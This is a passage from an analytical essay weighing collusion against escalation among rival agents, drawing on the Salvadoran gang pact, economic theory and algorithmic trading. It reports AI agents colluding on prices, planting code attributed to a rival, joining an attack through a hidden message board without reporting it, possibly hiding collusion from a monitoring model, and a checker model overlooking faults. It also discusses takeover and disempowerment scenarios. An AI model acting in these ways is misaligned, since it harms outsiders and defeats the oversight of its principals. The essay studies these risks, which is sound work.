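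This conflicts with the wholesaler's records, where payments rose by at least a fifth. Both findings may be right, because gangs charged more for valuable deliveries and raised those charges most after the pact, while the surveyed businesses had four employees on average. If so, the pact made larger businesses pay more and the smallest suffer more damage. The studies also define exposure to the pact differently, and business owners may report extortion less accurately than a company that kept records for its own accounts.

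### A rough count of lives and money

Gangs took about $786 million from Salvadoran firms in 2014, according to an estimate that Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer cite. If the pact raised extortion by 20% everywhere, it cost firms and their customers about $157 million a year. That figure overstates the extra extortion, because some areas had only one gang, but it leaves out price increases beyond the extortion.

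El Salvador had about 6.3 million people, so the 2015 murder rate implies roughly 6,500 deaths a year. A fall of nearly half would mean about 3,000 fewer deaths. If we assume, only for this calculation, that preventing one death is worth $500,000, the pact had to prevent about 315 deaths of outsiders a year to make up for the extra extortion.

| Deaths the pact prevented per year | Share that must be outsiders, if they lose $157 million | Share that must be outsiders, if they lose half as much again |
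|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (the whole fall in homicides) | 10% | 16% |
| 1,000 (a third of it) | 31% | 47% |

Many of the people the pact saved were gang members, who were contestants rather than outsiders. The pact may also not explain the whole fall, since 2015 was exceptionally violent and the government was increasing its own pressure on the gangs. The last column uses the ratio from the worked example on collusion, where buyers lost $1.50 for every dollar the sellers gained.

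On these assumptions, outsiders probably gained from the pact, though not by much if it caused only part of the fall in homicides. Brown and colleagues calculate that higher extortion offsets much of the benefit from fewer homicides, and possibly all of it. But if the pact prevented 3,000 deaths, valued here at $1.5 billion, the extra extortion would offset only about a tenth of that benefit. Their conclusion therefore requires far fewer lives saved, a lower value for each life, or a loss to consumers far above $157 million. The rise in drug prices makes such a loss conceivable.

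Neither calculation includes injuries, the fear of crossing a gang boundary, or the possibility that peace made the gangs stronger in the long run. Salvadorans were sceptical of an earlier truce, which the government helped arrange in 2012. In one survey, 47% said it mainly benefited the gangs and 16% said it mainly benefited the population.

### When a monopoly takes less

Other economists have given reasons to expect outsiders to gain when rivals unite. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, argued that selling less is an advantage when the product is harmful, although monopolies are usually criticized for selling too little at too high a price.

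Suppose the $20 product in the example market is a list of stolen passwords, and each list sold causes strangers *H* dollars of damage. A cartel raises the price to $60 and cuts sales from 80 lists a day to 40, which prevents 40*H* dollars of damage a day. If we ignore the buyers' losses, the cartel is better for outsiders for any *H*. If the buyers are innocent and the harm is a side effect, such as pollution, their loss of $2,400 a day counts too, and the cartel is better only when *H* is above $60.

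Buchanan also argued that police can watch a few criminal groups more cheaply than many. Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, examined the case for criminal monopoly when police supply criminals with something they need, such as protection from arrest. If a town has only one gang, officers can easily find it, which also makes it easy to sell the gang protection.

Buchanan's argument fits the killings in El Salvador better than the extortion. A cartel sells less because customers refuse to pay its price, but a shop that refuses to pay extortion risks an attack. Demanding more money therefore doesn't reduce the number of victims in the same way, and the number of payments the wholesaler made didn't fall.

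Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a roving bandit takes everything from a village because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles there and keeps the others out does better by taking only a part, so that people have a reason to produce more. He may even pay for protection and roads out of his takings. Olson used this to explain why many Chinese villagers preferred the warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed them heavily, to the bandits he drove away.

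The argument depends on how long the bandit expects to stay. Suppose he can take $100 from a shop today and ruin it, or take $40 a day and leave it open. If *r* is the chance that he keeps control of the street from one day to the next, taking $40 a day brings him an expected total of $40/(1 − *r*), which exceeds $100 when *r* is above 0.6. A bandit who expects a rival to displace him within a day or two therefore ruins the shop.

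Olson's secure ruler takes less than everything, but he still sets the tax that brings him the most revenue. In the example market, where competing sellers charge $20, that tax would be $40 per unit. It would raise the price to $60, leaving buyers as badly off as under a full cartel. They gain from his rule only if they were worse off before it.

*Corruption* (1993), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, described something worse. Suppose sellers in that market need official permits and compete with one another, so they add any bribe to the $20 price.

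| Who issues the permits | Price | Units sold | Officials collect | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who compete to issue the same permit | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 |
| Officials who act together as a monopoly | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Two officials who each control a different permit | $73 | 27 | $1,422 | $356 |

In the last row, each official sets a bribe of about $27 without considering the buyers it drives away from the other. Their combined bribe is $53 a unit, compared with $40 under the monopoly, but they sell fewer permits and collect less money overall. Coordinating would help both the officials and the buyers. If the officials instead compete to issue the same permit, each undercuts the other until the bribe disappears, so coordination hurts buyers badly.

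These theories make opposite predictions mainly because they assume different starting conditions. Peace helps people who would otherwise face roving bandits or a series of separate tolls, and it hurts people who were benefiting from a choice of sellers. The Salvadoran gangs fit neither description well. Only one gang collected at each place, so drivers had no choice of sellers even before the peace. Nor did they face a series of tolls that peace could remove. Trucks could usually pass through a neighbourhood without paying if they had no deliveries there, and Brown and colleagues found little relation between the size of a payment and the number of other payments on the same route.

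### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's idea in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using data on villages and mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Armed groups there could make money from gold and from coltan, a mineral used in electronics. Coltan is too bulky to hide easily, so a group can tax it at the mine, but miners can hide gold in a pocket.

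When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at coltan mines, where they set up illicit customs posts and provided protection. When the price of gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and taxed people there. So groups behaved more like Olson's settled bandits when they had something to tax repeatedly.

He also found that people were better off when the settled group was a militia or the Congolese army. That supports Olson, though it mattered who the bandits were and what they wanted. The outcome in El Salvador probably differed because the gangs there had settled in their neighbourhoods and collected regular payments for years before the pact, whereas many Congolese villages had faced raids. Salvadoran shopkeepers therefore already had most of the benefits Olson expected when a bandit settles down.

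### When peace helps outsiders

Let *E*<sub>war</sub> be what rivals take from outsiders while they fight, *E*<sub>peace</sub> what they take afterwards, and *D* the damage that the fighting does to outsiders. Peace helps outsiders if

*D* > *E*<sub>peace</sub> − *E*<sub>war</sub>.

The first condition is that the rivals did a lot of damage while fighting, compared with how much more they take once the fight ends. El Salvador may have met this condition because *D* included deaths and the gangs were already taking a great deal. Two sellers fighting on price take nothing above their costs, so in the example market peace could raise their takings from zero to $1,600 a day and cost buyers $2,400.

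The other two conditions, both from Olson, limit *E*<sub>peace</sub>. One is that the peacemakers share in outsiders' prosperity. Suppose a fraction σ of any gain to buyers eventually returns to the colluding sellers, perhaps because richer customers spend more with them. The sellers' best price is then (120 − 100σ)/(2 − σ).

| Share of buyers' gains that returns to the sellers | Price the sellers choose |
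|---|---|
| 0% | $60.00 |
| 10% | $57.89 |
| 50% | $46.67 |
| 100% | $20.00 |

A small share hardly restrains the sellers. Even when half of every gain returns to them, they add almost $27 to the competitive price. The condition therefore requires something close to a ruler's interest in a whole economy, and an ordinary seller's interest in keeping its customers solvent isn't enough.

Olson's second requirement is that the peacemakers expect to stay. Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer did not expect the Salvadoran pact to make the gangs plan further ahead because, they argue, neither the gangs nor the firms were confident it would last. Planning further ahead helps outsiders when it stops a bandit from ruining a shop, but hurts them when it stops a cartel member from cutting its price for a quick profit.

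### How much of this applies to AI agents

AI agents that work for separate principals would often not meet the condition about shared prosperity. A shop's agent gains when customers spend money there, but most of what makes a customer better off doesn't benefit the shop's owner. The closest parallel to Olson's ruler is the owner of a marketplace who takes a commission on every sale and loses money when high prices drive buyers away. Peace imposed by such an owner might harm customers less than peace among the sellers, though the owner would still have a reason to charge the highest commission sellers could bear.

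Whether agents plan for a long stay depends largely on their instructions. A company may last for decades, but its agent may be working toward this quarter's profit, and the owner can replace the agent overnight. In the vending-machine test, agents broke agreements quickly, sometimes for a gain of one cent. A developer could make an agent more patient, but the agent would then also be more likely to stick to a cartel's agreements.

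The amount of damage a conflict does to outsiders varies most from case to case. Ending the congestion in Anthropic's job queue would have helped everyone who needed the system, without necessarily raising any price. A truce between two shops that had only been undercutting each other would not benefit outsiders.

The Salvadoran evidence is a poor guide to AI agents in one important respect. According to Brown and colleagues, payments rose because peace freed gang members to collect money. If computing power is cheap, a company can run one copy of an agent to set prices and another to attack a rival, so ending the fight wouldn't raise prices by freeing agents to extract more money. Peace among agents could still raise prices by ending competition for customers, but the gangs had never competed for their victims' business.

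We can learn more from the pact about how the terms of a truce affect bystanders. The gangs are not known to have agreed on any amount, yet payments rose once each gang was secure in its own territory. Suppose the two poster shops' agents promise not to attack each other's websites. The pharmacy's patients are safer, and customers can still buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If the agents also promise that each shop will serve only its own half of the country, the patients gain no further safety, and each shop can charge a monopolist's price without discussing prices with the other.

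## Arguments over which harm is worse

The pact in El Salvador probably left outsiders better off, but only because the war before it had been so deadly. A truce between two poster shops would spare outsiders far less harm. Ranking the two harms in general requires reasons that hold across many cases.

### The case that escalation is worse

People who consider escalation worse can make three claims. Fighting destroys value, whereas collusion mostly transfers it. A government can tax the gains from collusion or return them to the victims. The worst fights do far more damage than the worst cartels, and much of that damage is permanent.

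In the example market, full collusion costs buyers $2,400 a day, of which $1,600 goes to the sellers and $800 goes to no one. When two agents knock a hosting company offline, nobody receives what its customers lose. An economist who adds up everyone's gains and losses will therefore count the cartel's harm as $800 a day, a third of what the buyers lose. But a buyer who pays $40 too much is $40 poorer whether or not the seller keeps the money. For outsiders, then, the distinction matters only if some of the money comes back to them.

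A 25% tax on profits would collect $400 of the sellers' $1,600 without anyone having to prove an agreement. But the money would go to the general public, and a seller might book its profits in another country. Courts can return more, because American law lets direct buyers claim three times the overcharge, or $4,800 a day. Buyers as a group would break even if half of all cartels were caught and paid in full.

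Victims of collusion can recover some of their money, but they shouldn't count on most of it. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that the American authorities had a 13% to 17% chance of catching a cartel in any given year. At 15% a year, they would catch more than half of cartels within five years. But the estimate is an upper limit, because it comes from cartels that the authorities did catch, and many claims settle for much less than triple damages. People who went without the product at $60 have no purchase to base a claim on. Where agents collude tacitly, there may be no claim at all.

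The claim that escalation has the worse worst case is stronger. Buyers can always stop buying, so a cartel can't take more from them than the full benefit they got from the product, which is $3,200 a day in the example. A fight has no such limit, because it can harm people who never dealt with either side. Some of that harm is also permanent, such as deaths caused by a hospital losing its network, whereas a court can order a refund years after an overcharge.

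The limit on what a cartel can take is less reassuring for products like insulin, because a buyer who is priced out could die. Some collusion also doesn't involve prices. If an AI model that checks another model's work agrees to overlook faults, the damage depends on what those faults are. Someone who fears escalation can reply that most products aren't insulin and most commercial agents don't supervise other AI systems. The poster shops fit that description, but some agents don't.

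AI models often used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but nobody knows how to convert that frequency into the probability of a real war. Multiplying a guessed probability by the harm of a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about war also has to accept it about collusion between AI systems that supervise one another.

### The case that collusion is worse

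The opposing case is that collusion is worse because it lasts longer, is harder to see, keeps rivals from exposing each other's abuses, and lets them put the effort they would have spent fighting each other into taking more from outsiders.

Rivals have a reason to end a fight and keep a cartel going, because they lose money every day they fight and make money every day they collude. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) found that the cartels economists had studied lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed quickly and some lasted for decades. The AI agents in the vending-machine test broke their agreements almost at once, but this is a weak objection because a broken agreement can leave prices high and agents can easily make a new one. A stronger objection is that fights also have lasting effects. If one seller drives out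 the other in a week and then charges $60 for five years, the harm from the fight lasts for five years too.

The two harms differ more clearly in how visible they are. People notice within minutes that a website is down, whereas a customer who pays $60 because sellers colluded has no $20 price to compare it with. So far, AI agents have colluded carelessly. They proposed price floors to each other in plain English, in emails that the researchers could read, which makes them easier to catch than executives who meet in private. Anderson doubts that this will last. If a developer adds a second model to penalise collusion while the training still rewards the profits from it, the agents have an incentive to collude more subtly, perhaps through hidden messages. Agents can also hide who carried out an attack, as they did when they planted code that seemed to belong to a rival, but the victims still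 see the damage.

The argument about silenced rivals starts from the fact that a seller gains customers by telling them that a competitor cheats. But every seller in a cartel gains from staying silent, and even a seller outside it has little reason to complain, because it can profit from the higher prices.

Something similar may have happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the swarm or stop it. He suggests that the agents that found the hidden message board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have contained few agents that would have reported it.

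Competition authorities in America and Europe exploit the rivalry that remains within a cartel. The first member to confess can escape punishment, so each has reason to fear that another will confess first. This approach seems harder to apply to two copies of one model whose owners don't know that a cartel exists. An owner could instruct its agent to report any proposal to fix prices, but would give up profit by doing so. Rivals who are fighting aren't reliable witnesses either, since they can benefit as much from a false accusation as from a true one.

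The last claim, that peace frees effort for extraction, comes from El Salvador. It is the weakest for AI agents, since a company can run one copy of an agent to fight and another to set prices. Peace does free money, so two sellers who stop spending $800 a day on a fight could spend it on lobbying against a new competitor. But if the lobbying was worth it, they could also have borrowed the money for it while they were fighting.

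The main argument against collusion is that it is likely and long-lasting, while the main argument against escalation is that its harm can be enormous. Comparing them requires estimating how likely each is and how much total harm it would do.

### How bad a fight has to be

Suppose a regulator must choose between two sets of rules for the agents in the example market. Under one, the agents will certainly collude fully. Under the other, they will compete, but there is a 5% chance of a fight that harms outsiders.

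If collusion costs outsiders $2,400 a day and lasts 20 days, it costs them $48,000. The fight is equally bad in expectation if 5% of its cost is $48,000, so its cost must be $960,000. More generally, if collusion has probability *k*, costs *c* a day and lasts *T* days, and the fight has probability *p*, the fight must cost outsiders

*k* × *c* × *T*/*p*

to be as bad. The table assumes that collusion is certain, so *k* is 1. If it were only 50% likely, every figure in the last three columns would halve.

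| Collusion lasts | Cost of collusion | Break-even cost of a fight with a 25% chance | With a 5% chance | With a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $48,000 | $192,000 | $960,000 | $4.8 million |
| 100 days | $240,000 | $960,000 | $4.8 million | $24 million |
| 5 years | $4.38 million | $17.5 million | $87.6 million | $438 million |

Levenstein and Suslow reported that cartels last about five years on average. In a market where buyers spend $1,600 a day when sellers compete, a fight with a 5% chance of happening would have to cost outsiders almost $88 million to match the expected harm from a cartel that lasts that long. Few fights between two small shops could cost that much unless they damaged something much bigger than the shops.

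Duration matters less if the agents also fight harder over a longer-lasting market. Suppose the prize they fight over equals the cartel's entire profit. For 20 days that is $32,000, and by the raffle formula the two agents together spend half of it, or $16,000. Each dollar they spend must then cost outsiders $60 to reach the break-even damage of $960,000. For 100 days they spend $80,000 and the break-even damage is $4.8 million, so the required damage per dollar is again $60. The number of days cancels out, and each dollar spent must cause $3/*p* of damage, which is $12 at a probability of 25% and $300 at 1%.

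#### Deaths

These calculations treat every loss as money. When American government agencies assess a regulation, they value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, a fight with about a one in ten chance of killing somebody reaches the $960,000 break-even point without doing any other damage. An attack that shuts down a pharmacy's ordering system could plausibly carry that much risk, but an attack on a shop's website probably couldn't.

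Counting deaths can also increase the estimated harm from the cartel. Suppose the product is an asthma inhaler, and over 20 days of collusion buyers go without 800 inhalers they would otherwise have bought. If one missed inhaler in 10,000 leads to a death that the buyer didn't foresee, the expected number of deaths is 0.08, worth $800,000. Including them raises the cartel's cost from $48,000 to $848,000, so a fight with a 5% chance of happening would have to cost about $17 million to be as bad. Hospital admissions rose after Salvadoran pharmacies raised their prices, which suggests that this case is plausible.

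#### Who bears the loss

A loss also matters more to someone who has less. A common way to represent this is to make the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to income, so that a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

Suppose the same 80 people each have an income of $30,000 a year and would each buy one unit a day at the competitive price of $20. Under full collusion, half pay more and the other half go without. If we assume for simplicity that all 80 share the $48,000 loss equally, each loses $600, or 2% of a year's income. The break-even cost of the fight now depends on how many people it harms.

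| People who share the damage from the fight | Break-even cost at a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 80 | $798,000 |
| 40 | $665,000 |
| 8 | $236,000 |

In the last row, each of the eight loses nearly a full year's income. Concentrating the damage on them cuts the break-even cost to about a quarter of $960,000. Since a cartel usually takes a little from many people, this kind of weighting mostly makes escalation look worse. It makes the cartel look worse when its customers are poor, as when the Salvadoran wholesaler passed on the cost of extortion by raising the price of staple foods.

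Many fights could also happen at once. If 1,000 separate markets each had an independent 5% chance of a fight, we would expect about 50 fights, and emergency services could plan for roughly that many. Anderson warns that when one instance of a model starts to misbehave in a given situation, other instances are likely to do the same. If all the agents share a model and react to the same trigger, there might be no fights 95% of the time and 1,000 simultaneous fights the other 5%. The expected number is still 50, but repairs would take much longer if every network failed in the same week. Timing matters less for collusion, because a thousand small overcharges in one week don't compete for the same repair crews.

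The regulator can't use the break-even calculation to choose between rules, because no one has measured *p* for AI agents at work. The calculation does show what each side has to establish. Someone who thinks a five-year cartel is better than a 5% chance of conflict has to name something worth $88 million, or several lives, that the agents could plausibly damage.

### Both harms in financial trading

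Of any sector, financial markets come closest to providing real figures for both harms, because trading firms already let software make most decisions. Their programs race to trade faster than one another, and simulations suggest that programs that learn could also collude.

The races begin when a price changes. If a contract based on American shares jumps in Chicago, the prices that traders have posted elsewhere for closely related assets are briefly out of date. The fastest program can trade at an old price before whoever posted it can cancel it. Firms have responded to each other's investments with microwave links, undersea cables and property next to exchanges, and in about a decade the race has moved from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. This fits the definition of escalation because the rivals keep trying to outspend one another, although they don't sabotage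 anything.

Ordinary market data don't record the losers of a race between trading programs, because an order that arrives too late never changes the list of available prices. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed ones. They found an average of 537 races per day in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up more than a fifth of all trading in those shares.

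The prizes totalled 42p for every £10,000 traded, or 0.0042%. Aquilina and colleagues scaled this up to about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For the worldwide figure, they assumed that other exchanges resemble London, and they left out bonds, currencies and futures.

The $5 billion is the value of the prizes, not what the firms spend to win them. Six firms won 82% of the races. If six equal rivals each had a chance of winning equal to their share of the total spending, they would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. If the fastest always won, they could spend nearly all of it. But investors pay the $5 billion however much the firms spend, because traders who post prices offer worse terms to cover the risk of losing a race. An agreement among the six firms to stop buying faster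 equipment would therefore save them money without reducing what investors pay. Investors would gain if exchanges grouped orders into frequent auctions, so that arriving a millionth of a second early no longer mattered. By the same estimates, this would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

The best-known evidence on collusion is a simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which put several Q-learning traders into an artificial market where only they knew an asset's true value. An informed trader makes the most by buying cautiously, because a large order reveals what the trader knows and pushes the price towards the true value. If rivals trade aggressively, they all lose that advantage.

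In markets with little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously together. If the price moved too far from the expected level, they all traded aggressively for about two periods, which reduced everyone's profit, and then became cautious again. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers withheld the previous price from the programs, this collusion disappeared.

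In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also made extra profits, but for a different reason. When a bold trade lost money through bad luck, the program rated it as a bad choice and rarely tried it again, so all the programs ended up trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that people can't collude without an agreement, which the researchers themselves say is absent. For the programs that punish one another, this objection is mainly about the word "collusion", because their conduct depends on their rivals' conduct and other investors lose money as a result. The objection is stronger for the timid programs, because each learned badly on its own and its behaviour doesn't depend on what the others do next. An investor on the other side of the trade loses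 money in both cases, but a regulator would need a different remedy for each.

| | Speed race | Collusion between AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Messages from a real exchange in 2015 | Simulated market |
| What the figure measures | Total value of the prizes | Extra profit compared with competing |
| Result | About $5 billion a year worldwide | About 10% with little random trading |
| Who pays | Investors who face worse prices | Investors who trade without the private information |
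| What it leaves out | What firms spend on speed | The cost to others of less accurate prices |

We can't subtract one result from the other, because one is in dollars and the other is 10% of an unknown amount. For collusion to cost investors $5 billion a year, the traders would have to earn $50 billion a year when competing, and the simulation doesn't show whether they do. It's also unclear how quickly real programs would learn to collude. The simulated ones took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of American trading days, although a firm could train its program in advance. The simulated traders also all used the same algorithm.

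The two harms also affect different people. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about the speed race, because its cost per trade is so small. In the simulation, collusion also made prices less accurate. That could affect people who never trade, such as the employees of a company that can't raise money because its shares are underpriced, but no one has estimated how much it would cost them.

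### When the agents are more capable than the people outside

So far, outsiders have had some protection because buyers can stop buying, victims can sue, and owners can switch agents off. If AI systems became much more capable than people, those protections might last only as long as the systems respected them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect such systems to collude whenever working together at people's expense makes their goals easier to reach, even if nobody programs them to. Collusion may also be easier for them than for people, since they can communicate quickly and perhaps inspect each other's workings, and copies of one system may share its goals. In the example market, collusion was limited because buyers could walk away, but people can't walk away from a group of agents that controls what they need to live.

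The same paper also gives a reason to fear conflict. Friendly AI systems might not be able to protect people from a single hostile one, because some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. If a hostile system released an engineered virus, friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months.

#### Would peace between AIs protect human property?

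The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about peace between AI systems. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the inhabitants to respect her property. He argues that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, people can live comfortably on their savings whatever the robots value.

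AIs might have a selfish reason to leave people's property alone. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that once seizing property becomes normal, everyone has to fear being next. Suppose people own $1 for every $100 that AIs own. If the AIs took all of it and divided it in proportion to what each already owned, each would become 1% richer. The seizure isn't worth it for an AI if it raises that AI's chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. The poorer people are compared with AIs, the smaller the risk needed to deter a seizure.

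This calculation depends on whether taking from people puts AIs at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply on their book's website (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*) that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave humans out. They also doubt that AIs would form a society with any use for property law. One system might get so far ahead that it dominates the rest, or several might build a single successor that represents all their goals. If AIs can reliably tell who is inside the arrangement, robbing those outside it needn't frighten any member, and the one percentage point falls to zero.

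This reply has some historical support. European settlers in North America kept careful records of who owned which farm while taking the land from the people who already lived there. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson concedes that everyone outside a small group could always agree to break the law and enslave or kill that group, and notes that people could do this to retirees today but don't. For human minds copied into software, he proposed letting the newcomers work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. The more contracts and debts connect two groups, the harder it is to attack one without damaging the other.

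The value of the comparison with retirees depends on why people leave retirees alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that the law protects a weak group only while those who hold most of the power stay committed to it. AIs may share that commitment if it comes from incentives that any agent would have, but they may not if it comes from empathy or a human tendency to conform. Retirees also look like an unusually favourable example, because most people expect to grow old, while no AI expects to become human.

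Salib and Goldstein (2026) think current law makes matters worse because an AI can't own anything or enforce a contract. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, no matter what the other side does. That is more dangerous than the example of the two agents sharing a market, where attacking made sense only if the other side seemed likely to attack. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides would have something to lose from a war.

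But AIs that can own property may also grow rich. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson lists the danger that the rich will outbid people even if peace holds. Suppose people and AIs each own half of the world's wealth, and that people's wealth grows by 2% a year and AIs' by 10%. After 30 years, people would own about 9%, without any theft. Hanson answers that a small share of a vastly richer world could still pay for a comfortable life. That is plausible for manufactured goods, whose prices may fall, but less so for land.

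#### Wars that neither side wants

Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) addresses the opposite risk to collusion, that powerful AI systems will fail to make peace. He includes destructive conflict and coercion among the failures that could be catastrophic, and draws on political science research on why states fight when both sides would prefer a deal.

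One reason is that each side may have private information about its own strength. Suppose two systems could divide resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 of them. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from a war, and they can easily agree on a split that gives both more. If each believes it has a 90% chance, each expects 54, and they fight because no split of 100 gives both that much. Greater intelligence might help them estimate their chances, but a system can gain by exaggerating its strength, which gives the other a reason not to believe its claims.

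Making each AI serve its own principal faithfully doesn't remove the danger of escalation because, as Hammond and colleagues note, principals with diverging interests can still come into conflict. It may even make outsiders into targets if the AI cares about them, since an enemy that wants to coerce an AI will threaten whatever it cares about. One proposal Clifton discusses is to give the AI an additional goal that matters to nobody else, so that an enemy would threaten that goal instead of people. This works only if the enemy believes the AI cares about the added goal as much as it cares about people.

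#### Losing influence without a war or a conspiracy

Andrew Critch describes a third route to harm in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies replace their managers with AI systems, one after another, because the companies that do so make decisions faster and outcompete the rest. They increasingly trade with each other rather than with people. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water. No AI attacks anyone, and the companies don't conspire. If one of them refuses to take part, another takes its place.

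The companies' owners could tell the AI managers to stop, but an owner who did so alone would lose business to competitors, so the owners would have to act together or ask a government to make them all do it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments may become less willing to step in. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. States that live mainly on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and a state that lives on taxes from automated companies might do the same. Each loss of influence also makes the others harder to reverse, since people with less money have less say in politics and so find it harder to protect their income.

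For most of Critch's story, the companies would count as independent rivals under the definitions used here, since each competes by offering its customers a better deal. People still lose, because fewer and fewer of those customers are human.

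## Whether an intermediate degree of competition protects outsiders best

Outsiders lose both when rival agents stop competing and when they start fighting. Outsiders therefore seem safest somewhere in between, where rivalry is strong enough to keep prices down but too weak to turn into sabotage. If so, developers and regulators should look for that level of competition. A simple model shows what finding it would involve.

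### A model of the trade-off

Let *x* be the intensity of rivalry, from 0 for full collusion to 10 for all-out conflict. Suppose outsiders lose 24(10 − *x*)² dollars a day from overcharging and 8*x*² dollars a day from spillover. At 0 they lose $2,400, as buyers do under full collusion in the example market. At 10 they lose $800, all of it from spillover. Two rivals together spend $800 fighting over a $1,600 prize, and I assume that each dollar they spend does a dollar of damage to other people.

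| Intensity of rivalry | Loss from overcharging | Spillover | Total harm | Total harm with nine times the spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 2.5 | $1,350 | $50 | $1,400 | $1,800 |
| 5 | $600 | $200 | $800 | $2,400 |
| 7.5 | $150 | $450 | $600 | $4,200 |
| 10 | $0 | $800 | $800 | $7,200 |

Total harm is lowest, at $600, when *x* is 7.5. Outsiders gain when *x* moves from 6 to 7, because this removes $168 of overcharge and adds $104 of spillover. They lose when it moves from 8 to 9, which removes only $72 and adds $136. Total harm is lowest where a small increase in rivalry adds as much spillover as the overcharge it removes. At that point, total spillover is three times the total overcharge. The two losses are equal when *x* is about 6.3, where total harm is $643.

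The last column uses a spillover of 72*x*², so each dollar of fighting does $9 of damage. The best point falls to 2.5, and harm there is $1,800. More generally, if each dollar of fighting does *s* dollars of damage, the best point is 30/(3 + *s*). Depending on *s*, the "intermediate" degree of competition that protects outsiders best can therefore mean that sellers compete hard or barely compete.

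Nobody has measured *s* for AI agents, so a regulator would have to guess. Choosing 7.5 when *s* is 9 costs outsiders $2,400 a day more than the best choice would, while choosing 2.5 when *s* is 1 costs them $800 a day more. If the two values of *s* are equally likely, the best setting is 3.75, closer to 2.5 than to 7.5.

The total also hides a disagreement among outsiders. In the poster example, the shops' customers would choose 10 and the pharmacy's patients would choose 0. At 7.5, the customers get nearly everything they want, while the patients bear $450 of damage a day from a rivalry that doesn't benefit them.

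### When the middle is not best

An intermediate degree of competition can be best for outsiders only if the first steps away from collusion do the most good, or the last steps towards conflict do the most damage. If both harms change at a constant rate, the best point is at one end. For example, if the overcharge costs 240(10 − *x*) and the spillover costs 80*x*, every step removes $240 of one harm and adds $80 of the other, so the best point is 10. If the spillover costs 720*x* instead, every step adds more harm than it removes, so the best point is 0.

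The first steps may not do the most good. Suppose each step in the example market cuts the $40 overcharge by $4. At *x* = 5 the price is $40, and buyers lose $1,400 a day rather than the $600 in the table. Later price cuts help buyers more than early ones because more people are buying by then. With the original spillover of 8*x*² added, total harm is exactly 2,400 − 160*x*, which falls all the way to *x* = 10, so no intermediate point is best. The table's figures require the overcharge to drop from $40 to about $8 in the first half of the scale. This could happen where products are identical and a single defector can destroy a cartel's price.

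An intermediate degree of competition can even be the worst for outsiders. Let *x* be the degree of competition, from 0 to 10. Suppose the loss from overcharging is 2,400 − 24*x*², which falls slowly at first, and the spillover is 800 − 8(10 − *x*)², which rises fastest at the start. Total harm is $2,400 at *x* = 0 and $800 at *x* = 10, but it reaches $2,600 at *x* = 2.5. Agents that have begun to sabotage one another but still match one another's prices would fit these curves.

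In some markets, the overcharge would also return when competition is most intense. If an all-out fight leaves only one seller, buyers again lose $2,400 a day, on top of the $800 of spillover. All-out conflict is then worse than full collusion, and stopping short of it helps both buyers and bystanders.

The claim that an intermediate degree of competition protects outsiders best risks being true by definition, because independent rivalry is in the middle of the scale and is defined as good for customers. Testing the claim requires measuring the intensity of competition by something other than its effect on outsiders, such as the number of sellers or how much of an agent's reward depends on beating its rivals.

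### Fixing one problem at a time

A regulator may be able to prevent collusion but not sabotage, or the reverse, and preventing only one can leave outsiders worse off. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold together. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) shows that if one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily make people better off.

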